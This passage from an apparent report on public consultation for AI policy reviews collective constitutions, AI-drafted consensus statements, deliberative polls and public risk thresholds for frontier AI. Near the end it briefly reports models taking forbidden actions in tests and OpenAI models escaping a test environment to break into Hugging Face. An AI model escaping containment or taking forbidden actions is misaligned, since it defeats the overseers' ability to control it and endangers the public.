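The ratings show how strongly people felt about each criterion, but people could give every criterion a 10 because rating one highly did not require rating another lower. Participants also never saw the criteria that others added, so they could not support each other's good suggestions.

The researchers released the full list of criteria and a shorter "core" version, which keeps up to four highly rated criteria per request and drops those that conflict. The full version is more useful for studying trade-offs because it keeps these conflicts. For a request about polygyny in Senegal, it includes both a demand to leave out religious commentary and a demand to explain the Islamic context, while the core version includes neither. Dropping the conflicting criteria apparently mattered little for predicting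 what most people prefer, since both versions predicted new choices about equally well, with the higher-scoring answer winning a little over 60% of the time.

*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping such disagreements in the text of an AI constitution. Each provision would be classed as settled, contested or deliberately left open. A contested provision would print the minority's wording beside the majority's, with equal standing and a note of who proposed it and why. To qualify, a disagreement must survive informed discussion, divide groups rather than individuals, and concern values rather than facts. The statements on liberty and the common good might qualify, but Anthropic's participants never had the informed discussion that would show whether their disagreement lasts.

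The proposal has been tested only in a computer simulation so far. In it, the constitution stayed stable when half the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as three quarters of the committee in charge acted in good faith. The simulation tested resistance to sabotage but didn't test whether real people would write anything useful.

This later work concerns how chatbots answer, an area where developers can act on the public's wishes by themselves. None of it covers who should be able to stop a frontier model or how long it should wait. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the feedback mechanisms the company is investing in, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a research survey, finds that such efforts do not seem to have been meaningfully adopted.

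### Statements drafted by AI

Organisers can have an AI system write a sentence that everyone likes instead of waiting for someone to write one. Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) did this for whole policies in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*. Representative samples of Americans read about a subject, wrote their views and voted on each other's. The researchers scored each response by its level of agreement in the demographic group that agreed with it least, and GPT-4, an OpenAI model, turned the highest-scoring responses into policy clauses. Experts revised the draft, a second sample commented on it and a third voted.

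Konya and colleagues produced guidelines on how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccines, and wars. Each took about two weeks, cost around $10,000 and involved more than 1,500 people. Overall support ranged from 75% to 81%, and it didn't fall below 70% in any demographic group. The expert revision is an advantage over Polis, because someone has to deal with unclear wording and unusual cases. But the final vote asked people whether they supported the policy and each clause, without making them choose between clauses. Konya and colleagues modeled their method on peace negotiations and note that final peace agreements often contain trade-offs as well as common ground, but the method finds only the common ground.

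*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system for small groups, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member writes an opinion on a question. A language model drafts several group statements, and another model predicts how each member would rank them. The system counts these predicted rankings as votes and shows the group the winning statement. Members criticise it, and the system drafts and selects again.

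In experiments in the UK, participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Their opinions also moved closer together, and the revised statements took account of the minority's criticisms. The preference is modest, but if a machine can do the job at least as well as a person, it could serve thousands of groups at once.

Selecting statements by predicted approval can still hide a trade-off. In the invented budget, each of the three groups of citizens wants a different pair of measures. Suppose the system drafts a statement for each pair and a fourth that calls for "a balanced programme of safety measures". Each group ranks its own pair first and the balanced programme second. The balanced programme then beats each pair by two groups to one. The Habermas Machine's method of combining rankings always selects a statement that beats every other in this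 way, so it would choose the balanced programme. Every group could accept that statement, but the official, who has money for only two measures, still wouldn't know which to fund.

The AI agents that represented fictional citizens in a study by Anthis and colleagues had the same difficulty until a budget forced them to disagree. Telling the system that every draft must name exactly two measures would solve the problem here. The system would then correctly report a three-way tie for these citizens.

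People may also be reluctant to take part if AI is involved. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,850 Germans read a description of a public discussion where either AI or humans carried out tasks such as moderation. Those who read about AI were less willing to join and expected a worse discussion. This is compatible with the British result, because the Germans judged a process from a description, while the British judged finished statements. But a consultation needs volunteers before it can show them a good statement. People who see AI as risky were especially put off, and losing them would be a problem for a consultation on AI risk.

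### Paying for informative answers

Organisers could also pay people for the quality of their answers, but this is difficult because nobody can look up the right answer to a question about values. Paying people for agreeing with each other would only teach them to guess what the majority thinks.

Drazen Prelec proposed a way round this in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004). Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give it. People earn a bonus if their answer is more common than the group predicted.

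Suppose the question is whether people would accept a 60-day wait for new AI models, and 40% say yes. Those who say yes predict on average that 35% will, and those who say no predict 20%. The typical prediction (a geometric mean) is about 25% for yes and 74% for no. The bonus for each answer is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its typical prediction.

| Answer | Actual share | Typical prediction | Bonus |
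|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 40% | 25% | +0.47 |
| No | 60% | 74% | −0.20 |

People who said yes earn more, even though they are in the minority. A second payment rewards accurate predictions of how others will answer. Honesty pays because a person's own opinion is evidence about what others think. Someone who would accept the wait knows of at least one such person, herself, so she should expect others to underestimate how many there are. The proof that honesty pays assumes many respondents, similar background beliefs and honesty from everyone else.

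The method has worked on a sensitive subject. John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) asked more than 2,000 psychologists about questionable research practices, and those given this incentive admitted to more of them. But the method rewards honesty, and an honest opinion can be badly informed. It also needs a fixed set of answers, so it can't be used to pay people directly for new proposals.

A related method, peer prediction, pays people according to how well their report predicts someone else's. It could help with the checklist if two citizens separately judged whether a proposal names an actor and a trigger, and earned more for agreeing on an unusual verdict than on a common one. This would give them a reason to read the proposal instead of just ticking "yes".

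None of the AI consultations above paid people in either way. Konya and colleagues, for example, paid participants by the hour, at $12 to $15. OpenAI gave grants to the ten teams for new ways of asking the public, but offered no prize for the public's proposals.

### Proposals with somewhere to go

A prize for the best proposal would give people a reason to work out the details, but it would also favour those who already write policy for a living. A chatbot can now produce a complete proposal in seconds, with actor, trigger, action and cost, so detail has become weaker evidence of effort. Judges would have to ask for something harder to invent, such as evidence that the proposed test can detect the danger.

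A promise to respond may encourage specific proposals as much as money does. The UK Parliament's petitions site accepts only petitions that ask the government or the House of Commons for a specific action, which excludes vague ones. The government replies to petitions with 10,000 signatures, and Parliament considers those with 100,000 for debate. Signatures therefore determine only which of the specific petitions get a response. The site has no questions about what the action would cost or what the signatories would give up for it.

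Beth Simone Noveck, a law professor who led the Obama administration's work on open government, argued in *Wiki Government* (2009) that public deliberation often has only an indirect connection to decisions, and that officials would learn more by giving people defined tasks. Her example was Peer-to-Patent, a project with the US patent office in which volunteers looked for earlier inventions that might show a patent application was not new. Their best finds went to the examiner handling the application. Volunteers knew what information would help, who would read it and which decision it could affect.

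The 2023 exercises offered much less. OpenAI promised to consider and respond to the findings of the wiki survey, which Noveck's research centre, the GovLab, advised on. Devine and colleagues acknowledge that their pilot had no link to a decision, whereas vTaiwan's consultations have had one through Taiwan's parliament. Participants who don't know what the organisers can change have little reason to write specific proposals rather than general hopes.

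A government could apply Noveck's approach to frontier AI by publishing a draft rule that leaves a question open. For instance, it could ask the public which test results should block a model's release, and promise to answer the ten best proposals in writing. Security researchers and biologists could reply at once, but most other citizens would first need to learn what the tests can detect and what delaying a release would hold up.

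## Learning and discussion before citizens choose

A deliberative method gives people information and time to discuss it before they answer. A citizen who has never heard of safety tests for AI models can read what such tests detect, hear what a delay for testing would hold up, and question someone who disagrees with her. People might then stop approving every measure, if they drop those that only sounded good or notice that some compete with each other.

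### From first survey to second survey

A deliberative poll surveys a random sample, gives them a briefing and a discussion, and then surveys them again. James Fishkin, who directs Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, developed the method. An early use on AI was a forum on chatbots in October 2023, which Meta, the owner of Facebook, ran with his lab in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, describe how it worked:

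1. The polling company YouGov surveyed 16,344 adults from its online panels, and 5,476 of them were interested in taking part.
2. The organisers invited 3,974 of these people to the forum. The other 1,502 became the control group, who would answer both surveys but take no part in the discussions.
3. Participants received a briefing on 38 proposals, with arguments for and against, which an advisory committee had checked.
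4. They met in small groups by video over a weekend. Software managed the queue of speakers, prompted quiet people, stepped in when someone was rude and moved the group through the agenda.
5. Each group wrote questions for panels of experts who disagreed with one another.
6. In the end 1,545 people took part. Nearly all of them completed the second survey after the weekend, as did 1,108 people in the control group.

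The control group is needed because opinions also change for reasons other than deliberation. Suppose support for a 60-day wait before the release of new AI models rises from 50% to 62% among participants and from 50% to 55% in the control group, perhaps because of something in the news. Only the 7-point difference can be attributed to the deliberation.

Stanford's online polls assign people to the two groups at random, as *Beyond Polarization* (2026) describes. This makes the groups alike at the start, but they may become different if participation is lower in one than in the other. In Meta's forum, 39% of the people invited took part, while 74% of the control group finished, since filling in a second survey takes far less effort than giving up a weekend. Those who took part in the forum may have been unusually open to changing their minds.

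Participants in these polls rate each proposal separately, but according to *Beyond Polarization*, they rank the questions they want to put to the experts.

A citizens' jury or assembly also recruits by lottery and gives people information, but its members write joint recommendations. *Deliberating the algorithmic future* (Pop Stefanija and Heyman, 2026) describes the aim as finding common ground and cites an OECD database of 733 cases up to 2023. Joint recommendations can specify who should do what, but they can also hide how many members disliked part of them, which a poll would record. A third method, the public consultation survey, gives each respondent a briefing and the arguments on both sides, with no discussion. It is much cheaper than a weekend of meetings and shows how information alone affects people's views.

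### Six proposals and six majorities

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 American adults in this way between 30 July and 7 August 2025. The program's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* gives the results, and its *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares them with results from March 2024.

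| Proposal | In favour, 2024 | In favour, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban deepfakes (realistic fakes made with AI) in campaign advertisements | 84% | 80% |
| Require labels on deepfakes | 83% | 80% |
| Government test before AI makes decisions that affect people's lives | 81% | 79% |
| Government audits of such systems already in use | 77% | 78% |
| Disclosure of how these systems were trained | 72% | 74% |
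| International treaty against autonomous weapons | 81% | 74% |

All six proposals won a majority overall and among both Republicans and Democrats. The most and least popular were six points apart, with a margin of error of three points. An official who could pursue only two of them would learn little more from these results than from an ordinary poll.

Between 59% and 69% of respondents found the arguments against regulating decision-making systems convincing, including the warning that caution would hurt innovation. Between 77% and 84% found the arguments in favour convincing. Since 79% wanted a government test, at least 38% of all respondents must have found an argument against it convincing and still supported it. These people accepted a stated drawback, but nobody told them how large it was.

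The survey can't show how much the briefing changed people's minds, because everyone received it. A random group that answered without the briefing would have provided a comparison. But officials need to know whether informed people still approve of nearly everything, and these people did. Colorado Politics' *Survey* (2026) reports similar results in one Colorado congressional district, where 71% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans supported government audits and 89% of each party wanted labels on deepfakes.

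Testing many more measures is one way to rank priorities without limiting anyone's choices. In August 2026, CSAIP, an American group that works on economic policy for AI, published *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy*, a survey on 79 policies, including wage insurance and taxes on AI. The survey presented arguments on both sides, then ranked the policies by popularity. With 56,000 respondents, even small gaps in support are meaningful, but the ranking doesn't show what anyone would give up.

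### What discussion adds to reading

In 2017 South Korea used a deliberative poll to decide whether to finish building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The organisers surveyed the participants before they had any information, again after presentations and study materials, and once more after a three-day discussion session. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) gives the share of participants with a stated preference who wanted to resume construction. The undecided share comes from the poll's official results.

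| Stage | Undecided | Resume, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|
| Before information | 36% | 57.0% |
| After presentations and study materials | 25% | 59.3% |
| After the three-day session | 3% | 59.2% |

The balance between the two sides hardly changed, but nearly everyone who had been undecided chose a side. Most decided during the three-day session, so reading alone would have left a quarter of the panel undecided. These figures have no control group for comparison, and the national argument about the reactors may also have helped some people decide. The government then resumed construction.

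The Koreans had to choose because nobody can both finish a reactor and abandon it. AI safeguards seldom exclude one another so neatly.

People can also do some of the rethinking by themselves. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) recorded opinions at the start, before a group discussion and after it. Among people who first reflected on the issue with an AI system, 30% had changed their level of agreement before the discussion began, compared with 17% in the control condition. Reflection led people to change their opinions sooner, but by the end of the discussion the overall change did not differ between the conditions.

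In November 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 503 people from the United States and India to discuss AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf, for instance by making a purchase. The lab's *People Shaping AI* describes the results in words rather than percentages. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones, but became more open to these if the user had to approve an action before it became final. They also wanted agents to ask users about cultural norms instead of guessing. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that people consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent.

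This is more useful than approval of "safe agents" because it distinguishes between uses and attaches a condition a developer could build. However, participants seem to have welcomed every safeguard without choosing among them. Neither account mentions a ranking or a budget, so a company with time to build only one of privacy controls, approval steps and disclosure would have to guess which people wanted most.

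### More positive after a weekend

Meta's chatbot forum is older but has more detailed figures. According to Chang and colleagues, participants in all four countries became more likely to think that AI had a positive impact. The share rose most in Spain, from about 66% to 75%. It rose by four to five points in the other three countries, to 82% in Brazil, 61% in Germany and 54% in the United States.

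These are changes among participants, before subtracting any change in the control group. The share of American participants who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot also rose, from 59.5% to 71.3%, and Chang and colleagues attribute the increase to the deliberations. Some participants probably did try a chatbot because of the forum, but chatbots were spreading quickly in late 2023 and some people would have tried one anyway, so subtracting the control group's change matters a good deal here.

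People can become more supportive of AI without losing interest in its faults. In Meta's forum, the statement that gained the most agreement across the four countries was that chatbots replicate biases in their training data, with agreement rising by more than 11 points in Spain and the United States. Even after the forum, Spain was the only country where a majority thought chatbots would make people feel less lonely.

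### A jury that had to ration electricity

The Brussels jury of about 20 residents considered how an AI system should distribute electricity during a fictional brownout, when there would be too little power for everyone. They had to decide which households would get power first, which meant that others would go without. Pop Stefanija and Heyman report that the jurors produced a list of prioritised households, a list of prioritised values, and conditions for putting those values into practice.

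That is close to the choice an official faces, and no other exercise in this section required it. A jury on frontier AI could work the same way. If a public testing agency had enough staff to examine half of the models released each year, jurors could decide whether it should first test the most capable models, the most widely used, or those whose weights anyone can download.

Pop Stefanija and Heyman think their own jury narrowed the problem too early, discouraged some kinds of knowledge, and risked producing principles as generic as the ones experts write. Jurors could set limits on the system, but the scenario assumed that software would share out the electricity, so they weren't asked whether the city should spend the money on avoiding brownouts instead. A jury of 20 also can't show how many people in Brussels would put the same households first.

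Other assemblies have been better at assigning responsibility than at ranking. Tech Policy Press' *Public Participation Is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* describes one in which participants blamed individual users for misusing AI, but a larger share thought developers and the organisations that deploy a system should answer for the harm it causes.

### Fifty-two people from Colorado

In October 2025 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll on Colorado's AI law, the first broad state AI law in the United States. The law covered software that makes or shapes important decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a flat, and did not deal with generative AI. According to the lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado took part, with control groups of 273 and 67. The participants discussed work, healthcare,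 housing, consumer rights, and the legal duties of the companies that develop and use these systems.

Sample size limits what such a poll can detect. If about half of each group supports a proposal, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 9 points between the national participants and their control group, and 18 points between the two Colorado groups. Even a large effect, such as a 10-point shift among Coloradans who deliberated, could therefore be indistinguishable from chance. The lab can measure smaller changes by following the same individuals, but only if their answers are fairly stable from one survey to the next.

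Organisers can address the complaint about small samples by running more groups. The software that moderated Meta's forum makes this affordable, and that forum had 393 participants in the United States alone. But a larger sample does not remove self-selection. Only 9.4% of the people YouGov first surveyed ended up in Meta's discussions. Chang and colleagues call the participants "highly representative", yet 65% of the German participants had the Abitur, the school certificate that qualifies people for university, a far higher share than among German adults in general. The organisers gave less weight to overrepresented groups, including the highly educated, but could not similarly correct for an interest in technology. Nearly 60% of the American participants had already used a chatbot like ChatGPT, whereas the Pew Research Center found four months later that 23% of American adults had used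 ChatGPT itself.

The Colorado law also shows how quickly a briefing can go out of date. Colorado never enforced the version that people discussed. A lawsuit led to a stay, because a replacement was already likely, and a narrower law followed in 2026 (Arnold & Porter, *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough*, 2026). According to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, a 2026 bill on automated decisions, which appears to be the replacement, gives people who receive an unfavourable decision the right to get an explanation within 30 days, correct wrong data and have a human review the decision. A deliberation about general choices, such as whether people should be able to appeal to a human, would have stayed relevant longer than one about the clauses of a particular text.

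### Who writes the briefing

People who know little about a subject depend on whoever informs them. The Maryland survey described the proposed rule as a preventative approach, "similar to how the government requires testing new drugs". The comparison is reasonable, but it may make the rule more appealing, because most people approve of drug testing. Opponents might have compared the same rule to requiring a permit to publish software, which sounds much worse.

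The Program for Public Consultation has experts from each side check that its material is balanced and that the arguments are the strongest available. These reviews seem to work, since most respondents found even the losing arguments convincing. This method works less well when there are more than two sides. Some specialists on frontier AI think that tests can catch dangerous abilities, others that the tests will miss them, and others that the danger is largely invented, so each group could sincerely consider a briefing by the other two unbalanced.

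Briefings also become outdated. Respondents to the Program for Public Consultation (2024) questionnaire read that bad actors might use more powerful AI to take down energy grids or seize control of weapons. The questionnaire introduced some of these worries as "long term or hypothetical". Few people would have objected to that wording in 2024, but by late 2026 four leading developers had reported models that took unplanned or forbidden actions during tests, so a reviewer might well ask for different wording.

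Organisers can measure a briefing's influence by giving one random half of the participants a version written by optimists and the other half a version written by pessimists, then checking whether both halves end up with the same priorities. The same method can be used for disputed estimates in a PVE.

### Forums that companies pay for

Meta chose the four countries for its chatbot forum, and all four have many Meta users. The corporate partners for the forum on AI agents were Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. Meta has also sponsored a forum on privacy and wearable AI devices, with 300 Americans and 250 Indians, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *AI Wearables*. The companies have an interest in the answers because they make or use these products.

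Alice Siu, associate director of the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, argues for company forums in *Let the Public Govern AI* (2025). She says small groups of employees now decide behind closed doors how AI systems behave. A forum with published results is an improvement on that. Another protection in the agents forum was that academics and nonprofit organisations vetted the briefing, and some of them answered participants' questions. One of them, the Collective Intelligence Project, also advised the organisers, according to the lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*. It knows the subject well, but it had already run exercises with OpenAI and Anthropic, so it was not an outsider to the industry.

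Sponsorship is more likely to affect a forum's agenda than to turn its results into propaganda. Meta's forum taught participants that chatbots repeat the biases in their training data, which a company that wanted only flattering answers would be unlikely to do. But the guiding questions of the agents forum were how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. Participants could ask for safeguards, and did, but the guiding questions did not include whether companies should wait before releasing agents, and fair discussion of the other questions can't make up for that omission.

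Lawmakers also hear the findings alongside AI companies. In December 2025 the lab helped run a symposium at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, where representatives of Meta and Cohere and two members of Congress discussed public attitudes to AI. This gives the findings a better chance of influencing decisions than most consultations have. It would be fairer if groups that want less AI also had the means to commission their own forums.

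*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), an essay by Landemore and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang, proposes a citizens' assembly on the pace of frontier AI, drawn from the whole of humanity and independent of both AI companies and national governments. They argue that rivals will slow down only if they trust each other to do the same, and that an observer paid by one of them cannot provide that trust. An independent assembly would not have a sponsor with an interest in the outcome, but someone would still have to fund it, write its question and choose its experts.

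### People who were not in the room

The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that people outside a deliberation have no reason to accept its conclusions. If the participants changed their minds a great deal, they disagree by the second survey with the public they came from. An official who follows them would impose a view that most voters have not reached.

*The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*, which Fishkin co-wrote, replies that the results represent what the whole public, including those who did not take part, would think under good conditions. This is a reasonable description of the evidence if the sample and the briefing were sound, but it would not persuade a voter who is told that she would agree with the policy if she knew more.

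How much this matters depends on how far opinion moved. In the Korean poll, the share in favour of resuming construction, among people who took a side, rose from 57% to 59%, so the final decision matched what most people with an opinion already thought. If a panel on frontier AI moved from 70% against a 90-day wait to 70% in favour, the government would need to explain the change. It could publish the arguments that changed people's minds and show them to a random half of a new national sample. If that half moved in the same direction, the arguments would also be persuasive outside the panel. If it didn't, the panel's change may have come from being with other participants, or from learning in more depth than a short text allows.

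### A budget after the discussion

Organisers can end a deliberative poll with a forced choice. In the invented example, the government can afford only two of three measures: testing, licensing and emergency shutdown capacity. Participants would choose two in the first survey, discuss what each measure achieves and what would happen without it, and choose two again at the end. They would have to discuss which measure to leave out, whereas a group that rates each proposal separately, as is usual, can agree that all three are good and move on.

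To separate learning from discussion, organisers would need three groups. This table shows an invented result for shutdown capacity.

| Group | Chose it before | Chose it after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys only | 67% | 68% | 1 |
| Briefing only | 67% | 72% | 5 |
| Briefing and discussion | 67% | 81% | 14 |

Learning accounts for 4 of the 14 points and discussion for another 9. Because each person picks exactly two of the three measures, the three shares add up to 200%, so testing and licensing must have lost a combined 14 points in the last group. If people rated the measures instead, a persuasive weekend could raise all three ratings. Each group would need roughly 500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a 9-point difference, and the discussion group would need more because its members influence one another's answers.

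Participants should make the final choice alone and in private, because a confident speaker can sway a small group. AI mediators could help groups summarise their arguments, as long as the mediators did not write the answer.

The first survey may affect answers to the second, since people who have announced a choice sometimes stick to it. Organisers could check for this by giving a random half of the participants the budget task only at the end.

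Researchers have already combined voting with discussion in smaller settings. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes two cases. Kultur Komitee, a Swiss citizens' panel, distributes money to cultural projects. Its members vote on the projects, an algorithm proposes how to divide the budget in proportion to the votes, and the members decide how much of the money to allocate by algorithm and how much by discussion. At a workshop on AI regulation in Taiwan in December 2024, participants gave their opinions on a set of statements before and after discussing them. On the statement that the market should deal with AI's effects on industry, 30% changed their opinion, which the researchers took as a sign of entrenched views. Neither case combined AI policy with dividing a budget.

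## Whether the answers can guide decisions on frontier AI risks

The case for asking citizens about frontier AI rests on four premises:

1. Decisions about frontier AI depend partly on values, so expertise alone can't settle them.
2. Citizens can form stable views on the values involved.
3. A structured method can find out what those views are.
4. The result is specific enough for an official to act on.

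Each premise can fail separately. People might hold firm views that surveys fail to record, or a survey might accurately record a view, such as "be careful", that is too vague for a regulator to act on.

### When values make the difference

A sceptic could argue that people who disagree about frontier AI really disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. Nearly everyone would wait two months to avert a likely catastrophe, but few would if the danger were imaginary. On this view, governments need better forecasts rather than surveys of what people value.

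How far the sceptic is right depends on the numbers. Suppose safety tests would delay a new model by two months. The table uses three exchange rates between delay and risk: one from the invented choice experiment, one implied by Noetel's Australian survey, and one derived from Jones's figures. Dividing two months by each rate gives the smallest reduction in risk that would justify the delay.

| Delay people would accept per percentage point of risk | Risk reduction that justifies two months |
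|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.5 points |
| 27 months | 0.07 points |
| 118 months | 0.02 points |

People at all three rates would wait if the tests removed a percentage point of risk, and none would if the tests removed only a thousandth of a point. People's values change the decision only within a range between those two figures, and that range spans a factor of about 30. But specialists' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe differ by a factor of a hundred or more, so the sceptic is right about many decisions.

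When experts disagree, regulators still face a question of values. Suppose half the experts think the tests would remove one point of risk and half think they would remove nothing. A regulator could act on the average, act on the more worrying estimate, or wait until most experts agree. The choice depends on whether it is worse to delay a harmless model or to release a dangerous one, and better forecasts won't settle that. Citizens can have a view on it without estimating the risk.

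### Who sets a risk threshold

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) defines a risk threshold as a limit on how much estimated risk is acceptable. The British nuclear industry has two. A risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is "unacceptable", and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". Between the two, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, taking cost into account.

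The British limits go back to an early attempt to involve the public in such decisions. Frank Layfield, the inspector who led the inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, recommended that the safety regulator publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable. The regulator did so in 1988, took comments and issued a revised version in 1992.

Using two risk limits would also suit the division of labour that Rose and DemocracyNext propose for AI, in which experts judge the facts and citizens judge the values. Citizens could set one level of risk that no benefit justifies and a lower one that needs no further precautions. A choice experiment could estimate how they trade risk against benefit between those levels.

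The nuclear figures would not carry over to AI. They cap the risk to any one person, in practice one of the few who live near a plant. A 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an accident that killed everyone would expose each person to the same individual risk, yet most people would think it far worse. Citizens would also need to know what the number applies to. If they accepted a risk of 1 in 10,000 for each new model, and developers released 50 such models a year for ten years, the combined chance of catastrophe would be about 5%, nearly 500 times the risk accepted by someone who thought the number covered all the models together.

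Specialists have done most of the work on AI risk thresholds so far. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) drew on a round table in Berkeley and an online workshop, with people from universities, industry, civil society and government. Consulting specialists is a reasonable way to estimate a risk, but a worse way to decide how much of it everyone else should accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* mentions public consultation as a possible input.

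Developers may not be using the public's answers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 0% for consulting the public or regulators, having found no evidence that it had asked people what level of risk they would accept. The company's thresholds, as the assessment describes them, match those of OpenAI, so it may be OpenAI, which has unusual experience of asking the public about its chatbots.

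Noetel's Australian survey comes closer to asking how much risk people would tolerate, but a regulator couldn't tell from the answers where to set the limit. Nearly everyone expected AI to be at least as safe as flying, yet most people backed a ten-year delay that would still leave a risk of catastrophe 150,000 times as high as his figure for the risk of dying on one flight. These answers don't necessarily contradict each other, because people can back a delay without accepting the risk that remains, and the risk of one flight is hardly comparable with the risk of a whole technology.

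A House of Commons committee wants British ministers to decide what AI risks society should accept, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, would supply the evidence, and a new regulator would enforce the ministers' decisions. In November 2026 the committee, which covers business, innovation, science and trade, listed ten weaknesses in the country's AI safeguards, including missing risk thresholds. The committee heard that companies currently apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them.

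There are good reasons to leave the decision to ministers, who can weigh AI against hospitals and defence and whom voters can remove. But few people choose a government for its AI policy, so elections give ministers almost no information about where the public would set a threshold. A structured survey could provide that information and still leave the decision with ministers, who would have to explain themselves if they set a looser threshold than the public wanted.

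### Decisions that nobody can take back

Citizens' views about chatbots are probably more stable than their views about catastrophes. People who ask for a bolder chatbot can change their minds if they dislike it, but they can't learn from experience that they accepted too high a risk of extinction. Survey respondents also often react similarly to large and tiny risks.

A majority's agreement also counts for less when the harm is permanent. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* includes the consent of affected individuals among the grounds for accepting a risk. If 70% of a sample accept a risk of catastrophe, the other 30% have not consented but would die in it too, and future generations can't be surveyed.

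These objections are serious, but they apply to anyone who might make the decision. Experts have no more experience of extinction than anyone else, and a minister who accepts a risk for 69 million people has not obtained their consent either. Citizens can also hold steady views on choices with very long-term consequences. When South Koreans discussed whether to finish two nuclear reactors, the balance between the two sides hardly moved.

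One precaution would be to treat answers that allow more risk with more suspicion than answers that allow less. For instance, the law could set a maximum risk that public input could lower but not raise. This rule can also cause irreversible harm, such as when a patient dies while a useful system is on hold. Any survey used in this way should therefore describe what people lose by waiting as concretely as it describes the catastrophe.

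Organisers should also ask separately about steps that can be reversed and steps that can't. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but the Commons committee heard that some models cannot reliably be recalled once people have copied them widely. Citizens might accept 30 days of testing for the first kind and 180 days for the second, and a single question about "new models" would not show that difference.

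### Evidence that citizens cannot see

A structured method records what people think about the facts they are given, and some of the most important facts about frontier AI are secret. For example, a report on how a model helped with a biological weapon could help someone build one, so participants would have to rely on an official summary. Whoever wrote the summary could make the danger look larger or smaller than it is.

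One way round this is to ask citizens for the rule before the evidence exists. A survey could ask: "If government testers find that a model gives a beginner real help with a biological weapon, should its release wait until the developer fixes the problem, even if that takes six months?" To answer, people need to understand what the finding would mean, but not how the test works. The testers can later apply the rule to results that stay secret. Britain has a small group of parliamentarians, the Intelligence and Security Committee, that examines secret material on the public's behalf. A similar body could check whether the testers applied the rule honestly.

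This solution depends on trust in the testers, which may be lacking if the "none of the above" answers in RAND's survey meant distrust. But giving participants security clearance would be worse, because vetting is slow and would exclude some kinds of people from the sample.

### Other countries and short deadlines

A precise answer is of little use to a government that can't act on it. Companies in the United States and China build most frontier models. If British citizens chose a 90-day wait, their government could delay a model's sale in Britain, but the model could still run elsewhere and cause a catastrophe that reached Britain.

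Supporters of national bans on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, recognise this problem. A British bill to ban it and a similar American proposal from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar both seek international agreement, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026).

Surveys can ask separately how long a wait people would accept if Britain acted alone, if the United States joined in, and if China did too. If the typical answers were 30, 60 and 120 days, a British negotiator could offer a longer wait in return for wider participation. A single answer of 60 days would not support that offer. But the public in other countries may want something different, as the Chinese preference for national rules in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey suggests.

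Consulting the public can take less time than other parts of policymaking, which weakens the objection that it is too slow. Konya and colleagues needed about two weeks for each of their guidelines for AI assistants. By contrast, the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights began its inquiry in July 2025 and took 14 months to publish its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The government then had two months to reply, but the deadline passed "with no commitments", according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. However, a briefing on loss of control that both optimists and pessimists accept would probably take longer than two weeks to write.

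No consultation could help during an emergency like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face, because officials would have to act within hours. Citizens could still help set the rules for such cases beforehand, and a standing panel, already recruited and briefed, could review the response a few weeks later.

### Few exercises about catastrophe

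Most of the evidence that citizens can do this kind of work comes from topics other than AI. The table groups the main exercises that asked real people structured or detailed questions about AI.

| Subject | Exercises |
|---|---|
| Catastrophe or loss of control | Noetel's survey; Fathom's questions on slowing AGI; 10 of the 136 statements in the Collective Intelligence Project's wiki survey |
| Cyberattacks and biological research | Some of the budgets in the experiment by Anthis and colleagues |
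| Chatbots and generated content | Anthropic's public constitution; OpenAI's collective alignment; the guidelines by Konya and colleagues; Meta's chatbot forum; both experiments with quadratic voting |
| Agents | The Stanford lab's forum with Meta and other companies |
| Decisions about people and public services | The Colorado deliberative poll; the Brussels jury; most of the Maryland survey |
| Several uses, or AI in general | Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment; the Polis consultation by Chatham House and its partners |

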